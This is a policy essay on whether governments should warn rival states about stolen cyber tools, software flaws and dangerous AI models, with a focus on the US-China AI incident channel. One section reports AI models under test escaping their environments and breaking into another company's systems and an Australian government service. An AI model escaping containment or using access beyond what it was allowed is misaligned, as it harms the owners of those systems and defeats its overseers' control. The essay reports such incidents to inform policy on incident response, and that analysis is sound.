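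The best-known flaw that the NSA kept secret is the Windows flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and told Microsoft only after it feared that someone had stolen the tool it used to exploit the flaw. The warning came late, but it let Microsoft release a patch before the thieves published the tool. However, Microsoft did not say in its security notice that a spy agency's attack tool had been stolen, so hospitals had no special reason to install that patch before others.

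WannaCry, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, hit the American delivery company FedEx, Russia's interior ministry and petrol stations in China. Weeks later, a second attack used the same tool. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes that attack as the "most devastating cyberattack in history". American and British officials traced it to Russian military hackers who were targeting Ukraine, but it also struck Rosneft, the Russian state oil company.

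The United States and China both seem to be preparing cyber operations against each other's infrastructure. In February 2024, US agencies said that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had gained access to American energy, water and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a conflict. China denies this, and in 2025 it accused the NSA of breaking into its national time centre. A government that has broken into a rival's infrastructure is unlikely to warn the operators about the method it used.

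It is hard to argue that international law requires a state to announce its own secret weapons. It is easier to argue for a narrower duty, under which a state that learns its tool has escaped should tell the makers of the affected software and, in general terms, everyone else. Albania's duty in the Corfu Channel case was similar because it rested on Albania's knowledge that passing ships were in danger. A warning about a stolen model would matter even more than the warning did in 2017, because no patch can disable the model. But to give that warning, a government would have to admit the theft.

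### A model under test breaks into a foreign company

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June another OpenAI model, also in an internal exercise, entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

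Australia is an American ally, but if the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its security staff would have seen an intrusion from American servers and had good reason to blame the NSA. The developer would have had a duty to tell the ministry immediately which machines and accounts its model had used. The US government would have had a duty to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. China would have the same duty if a Chinese model broke into an American hospital's network.

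A warning is more likely here than in the other cases, because both governments want the intrusion to end and neither wants to respond to an accident as if it were an attack. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by ThePrint, thinks both governments want to be able to handle a crisis that crosses borders. A warning mainly hurts the developer, which has to admit that it contained a test badly and may face claims for damages.

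The harder problem is convincing a rival that an intrusion was accidental, since a spy agency caught in a foreign network might say the same. The developer could prove its account by handing over the full record of the model's actions, but that record would show the rival how the model attacks. A neutral testing institute might check the record and confirm the account without sharing the record, if both governments trusted the institute enough.

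### Warnings to Iran and Russia

The United States already has a policy of warning people in danger, including those whose governments it regards as enemies. A July 2015 directive from its Director of National Intelligence requires intelligence agencies that learn of a specific, impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone to warn the target or whoever protects the target. FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) notes that the directive covers foreigners as well as Americans, and places of business as well as people. Agencies can warn anonymously to protect a source, and can withhold a warning that would unduly endanger American personnel, intelligence methods or operations.

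FAS notes that no court or statute had required the agencies to adopt this process. Congress has since written part of it into 50 U.S.C. § 3374, but that provision concerns Americans inside the United States.

In January 2024 two bombs killed around 90 people in Kerman, Iran, at a memorial for Qassem Soleimani, a general the United States had killed four years earlier. American officials said afterwards that they had privately warned Iran that Islamic State was planning an attack. On 7 March the US embassy in Moscow publicly told people to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, and American officials say they also warned the Russian authorities directly. On 19 March President Putin dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow.

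Neither warning prevented the attack, and in the Russian case distrust of the sender may have been part of the reason. Earlier information from the CIA had helped stop a bombing in St Petersburg. Putin telephoned Donald Trump in December 2017 to thank him for it, and the Kremlin said that Russia's services would pass on similar information in return.

These cases show that a state will warn an enemy even at some risk to its sources. They are weaker evidence that states would warn each other about software flaws. Islamic State was an enemy of all three governments, whereas a cyber warning might thwart attacks by the sender's own agencies. Iran could not use the warning it received to bomb anyone else, but a government that learns of a software flaw can use it against third countries until they patch it. The information about Kerman also stopped being useful after the attack, while an unpatched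 flaw may stay useful for years.

The directive's wording is also narrow. Soon after it was published, emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) raised the question of whether the duty covered hacking. A plot to shut down the ventilators in a named hospital would arguably meet the directive's test, because people would die. A plot to steal a bank's money would not, and neither would the release of a model that might help someone attack an unspecified hospital. The nearest match among the four scenarios is a model that has already broken into a foreign hospital, but the harm there is accidental and the directive refers to intentional killing.

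### A simple model of the choice

Set morality aside for the moment and suppose that a government cares only about its own country. It gains by warning a rival when

s × H > I

where H is the harm that the warning would prevent in the rival's country, s is the share of that harm that would come back to the warning state, and I is the value of the intelligence it would lose.

Cyberattacks on a rival's infrastructure are most likely to cause harm at home when they hit banks, whereas a ruined water pump in Chengdu would have almost no effect on New York. In November 2023, criminals locked the computers of the New York brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The attack disrupted trading in US government bonds and left the firm temporarily owing the American bank BNY Mellon $9 billion.

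All the figures below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| What the warning is about | Harm prevented (H) | Share that returns (s) | Gain to the warning state (s × H) | Intelligence lost (I) | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's capability, to the rival's banks | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 50 | Yes |
| A model's capability, to the rival's waterworks | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 50 | No |
| A flaw in software used worldwide | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
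| A flaw in a controller that only the rival uses | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 1,000 | No |

On these numbers, a selfish state would warn a rival about threats to banks and common software but not to waterworks. The calculation is too generous to governments in that some officials would count damage to a rival as a gain. It may also be too harsh, because a capability warning about a model that everyone already knows to be dangerous reveals almost nothing. If the value of I were $10 million rather than $50 million, the state would warn about waterworks too.

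### What repeated dealings change

The calculation looks different if the two states expect to deal with each other for years. Suppose that each has one warning about the other's waterworks to give every year, and that each stops for good once it catches the other keeping quiet. Warning now costs a state something (I minus s × H) but keeps the other side's warnings coming, and those prevent harm at home, all of which the state feels. It does better to keep warning if

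d × (δ ÷ (1 − δ)) × (b − c) > c

Here c is a state's net loss from giving a warning, b is the harm the rival's warnings prevent in that state each year, and d is the chance that the rival would notice if the state withheld a warning. δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the state values next year's gains compared with this year's, allowing for the chance that the arrangement collapses.

If b is $2,000 million and δ is 0.8, the future is worth four times one year's net gain. For the capability warning to waterworks, c is $30 million. Staying silent would save that amount but put 4 × $1,970 million, or $7,880 million, at risk, so warning pays if the rival has even a 0.4% chance of noticing the silence. For the flaw in the controller, c is $980 million and the future is worth $4,080 million, so warning pays only if the chance of being caught is above 24%.

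The chance of detecting a failure to warn differs greatly between kinds of warning. A company usually launches its model in public, so everyone can see at launch whether its government gave notice. A security flaw that a spy agency keeps secret may never come to light. Repeated dealings therefore make warnings about model capabilities quite stable between rivals, but do far less to sustain warnings about flaws.

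The model also assumes that both sides have equally many warnings to give. If the American labs stay ahead, China might have a comparable warning to give only one year in five, which cuts b to an average of $400 million a year. The capability warning is still worth giving for Washington if the chance of detection is above 2%. The warning about the controller is not worth giving at any chance of detection, because it costs Washington $980 million and returns $400 million. China would mainly contribute notice of open-weight releases. These notices may be worth more than one would expect from their number, because no developer can switch off a published model.

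### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the talks did not continue after the US changed presidents.

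Talks between the US and China on AI started again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. According to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue.

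Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) reported that on 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). That omission probably made it easier for Beijing to accept. By 26 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

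In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That isn't a promise to tell China about a particular model. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list testing before release.

As agreed, the channel covers incidents, such as a model breaking out of a test, but does not clearly cover a lab's plan to release a model. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what the other side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In April, *Designing escalation criteria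 for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) had found that no government had working criteria for when an incident should go beyond national handling, and it proposed a common set.

Trump and Xi's third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, settled little of this in public. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Afterwards Bessent said one of the trip's main achievements was an agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

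Past crises suggest that a hotline between rival states may go unused. China did not answer American calls after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. China also left a military line unused during the disputes over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and over a Chinese balloon in 2023. A call on that line requires 48 hours' notice, long enough for an intruder to finish and leave.

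Most of those calls came when one side was angry with the other, which is when an AI accident would need explaining. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend copying a more modest arrangement, the regular meetings where the two countries' officers discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. They say such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways.

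### The Financial Stability Board

American and Chinese officials also sit together on the Financial Stability Board. China sends its central bank, finance ministry and financial regulator, and the United States sends the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator. The Board kept meeting through 2022 and 2023, while the military line was silent. At the Mythos briefing planned for the Board in May, Chinese officials would have heard an American company's account of its model.

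In the model above, warning a rival benefits a state most in finance, because so much of the harm from an attack would spread back to that state. Central bankers are also less likely than generals to treat a notice about hacking as a threat. A developer that wanted to tell China about its next AI model without seeming to do Beijing a favour could brief the whole Board and let the Chinese members pass the information on at home.

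But the Board has no emergency line, and central banks have no authority over waterworks. A warning given to the Board would protect Chinese utilities only if Chinese officials passed it to another ministry. Chatham House suggests preparing backchannels hosted by countries such as Switzerland, Singapore or Britain in case the bilateral talks stall. These could help with an accident, since a third government might be the only one still in contact with both sides.

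### Reciprocity or unconditional warning

People who favour reciprocity think the United States should warn China only as long as China warns back, because a state that gets warnings unconditionally has no reason to send its own in return. If American developers refused to send details of flaws to China until it changed the 48-hour rule, Chinese manufacturers would also have a reason to lobby against the rule. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. An exchange in which each side can see what it is getting may be the most likely to survive the next dispute.

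However, withholding warnings would harm people who had no part in writing the reporting rule, such as patients in a Wuhan hospital, while the ministry that wrote it would hardly notice. Strict reciprocity is also hard to start, because each side can wait for the other to go first. And refusing to send details of flaws in a Chinese controller would leave every other country that bought it unprotected too.

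For capability warnings and notice of accidents, the case for warning rivals unconditionally is much stronger than the case for requiring reciprocity. The sender gives up little by sharing either, and the Five Eyes agencies have already shown that they see no need to hide general warnings from adversaries. The unconditional case is weaker for unpatched flaws, because under China's rule a warning also helps Chinese intelligence. Even then, it is sensible to tell the maker and work quickly towards a patch, since otherwise the flaw stays open to everybody. Reciprocity makes most sense for detailed test results, because a state gives up more by sharing them and can release them in stages. Rivals hardly offer each other early access to models, though Brookings lists China's access to American models among the questions that the talks have to address.

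### Testing the channel

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary messages were. The Soviet embassy had been sending its telegrams home by commercial messenger, according to Lawfare. Operators at both ends have since sent test messages every hour, so each side knows that the line works and that someone is monitoring it.

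Washington and Beijing could do something similar in a few weeks. Each would name an office that is staffed day and night and can reach its national CERT. Once a month, without notice, one side would send the other an invented report, for example that a model had left its test environment and entered a power company's network in the other country. They would record how long the reply took and how long the message took to reach someone at the company. If replies came within an hour, the channel would be useful for real accidents. If drills went unanswered whenever the two governments fell out, as the calls in 1999 and 2001 did, developers would need to contact foreign CERTs themselves.

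We would learn more from a first real warning than from any drill. The easiest one for Washington would be to notify China's national CERT a week or two before an American developer releases its next model, giving the release date and the main test results. This would reveal little that the launch itself would not. If Beijing sent a comparable notice before a Chinese lab published a strong open-weight model, both governments would have a reason to try harder kinds of warning. If Washington learned of the model only once it was available to download, the case for exchanging anything more sensitive would be weak, though sending another general warning would still have almost no downside.
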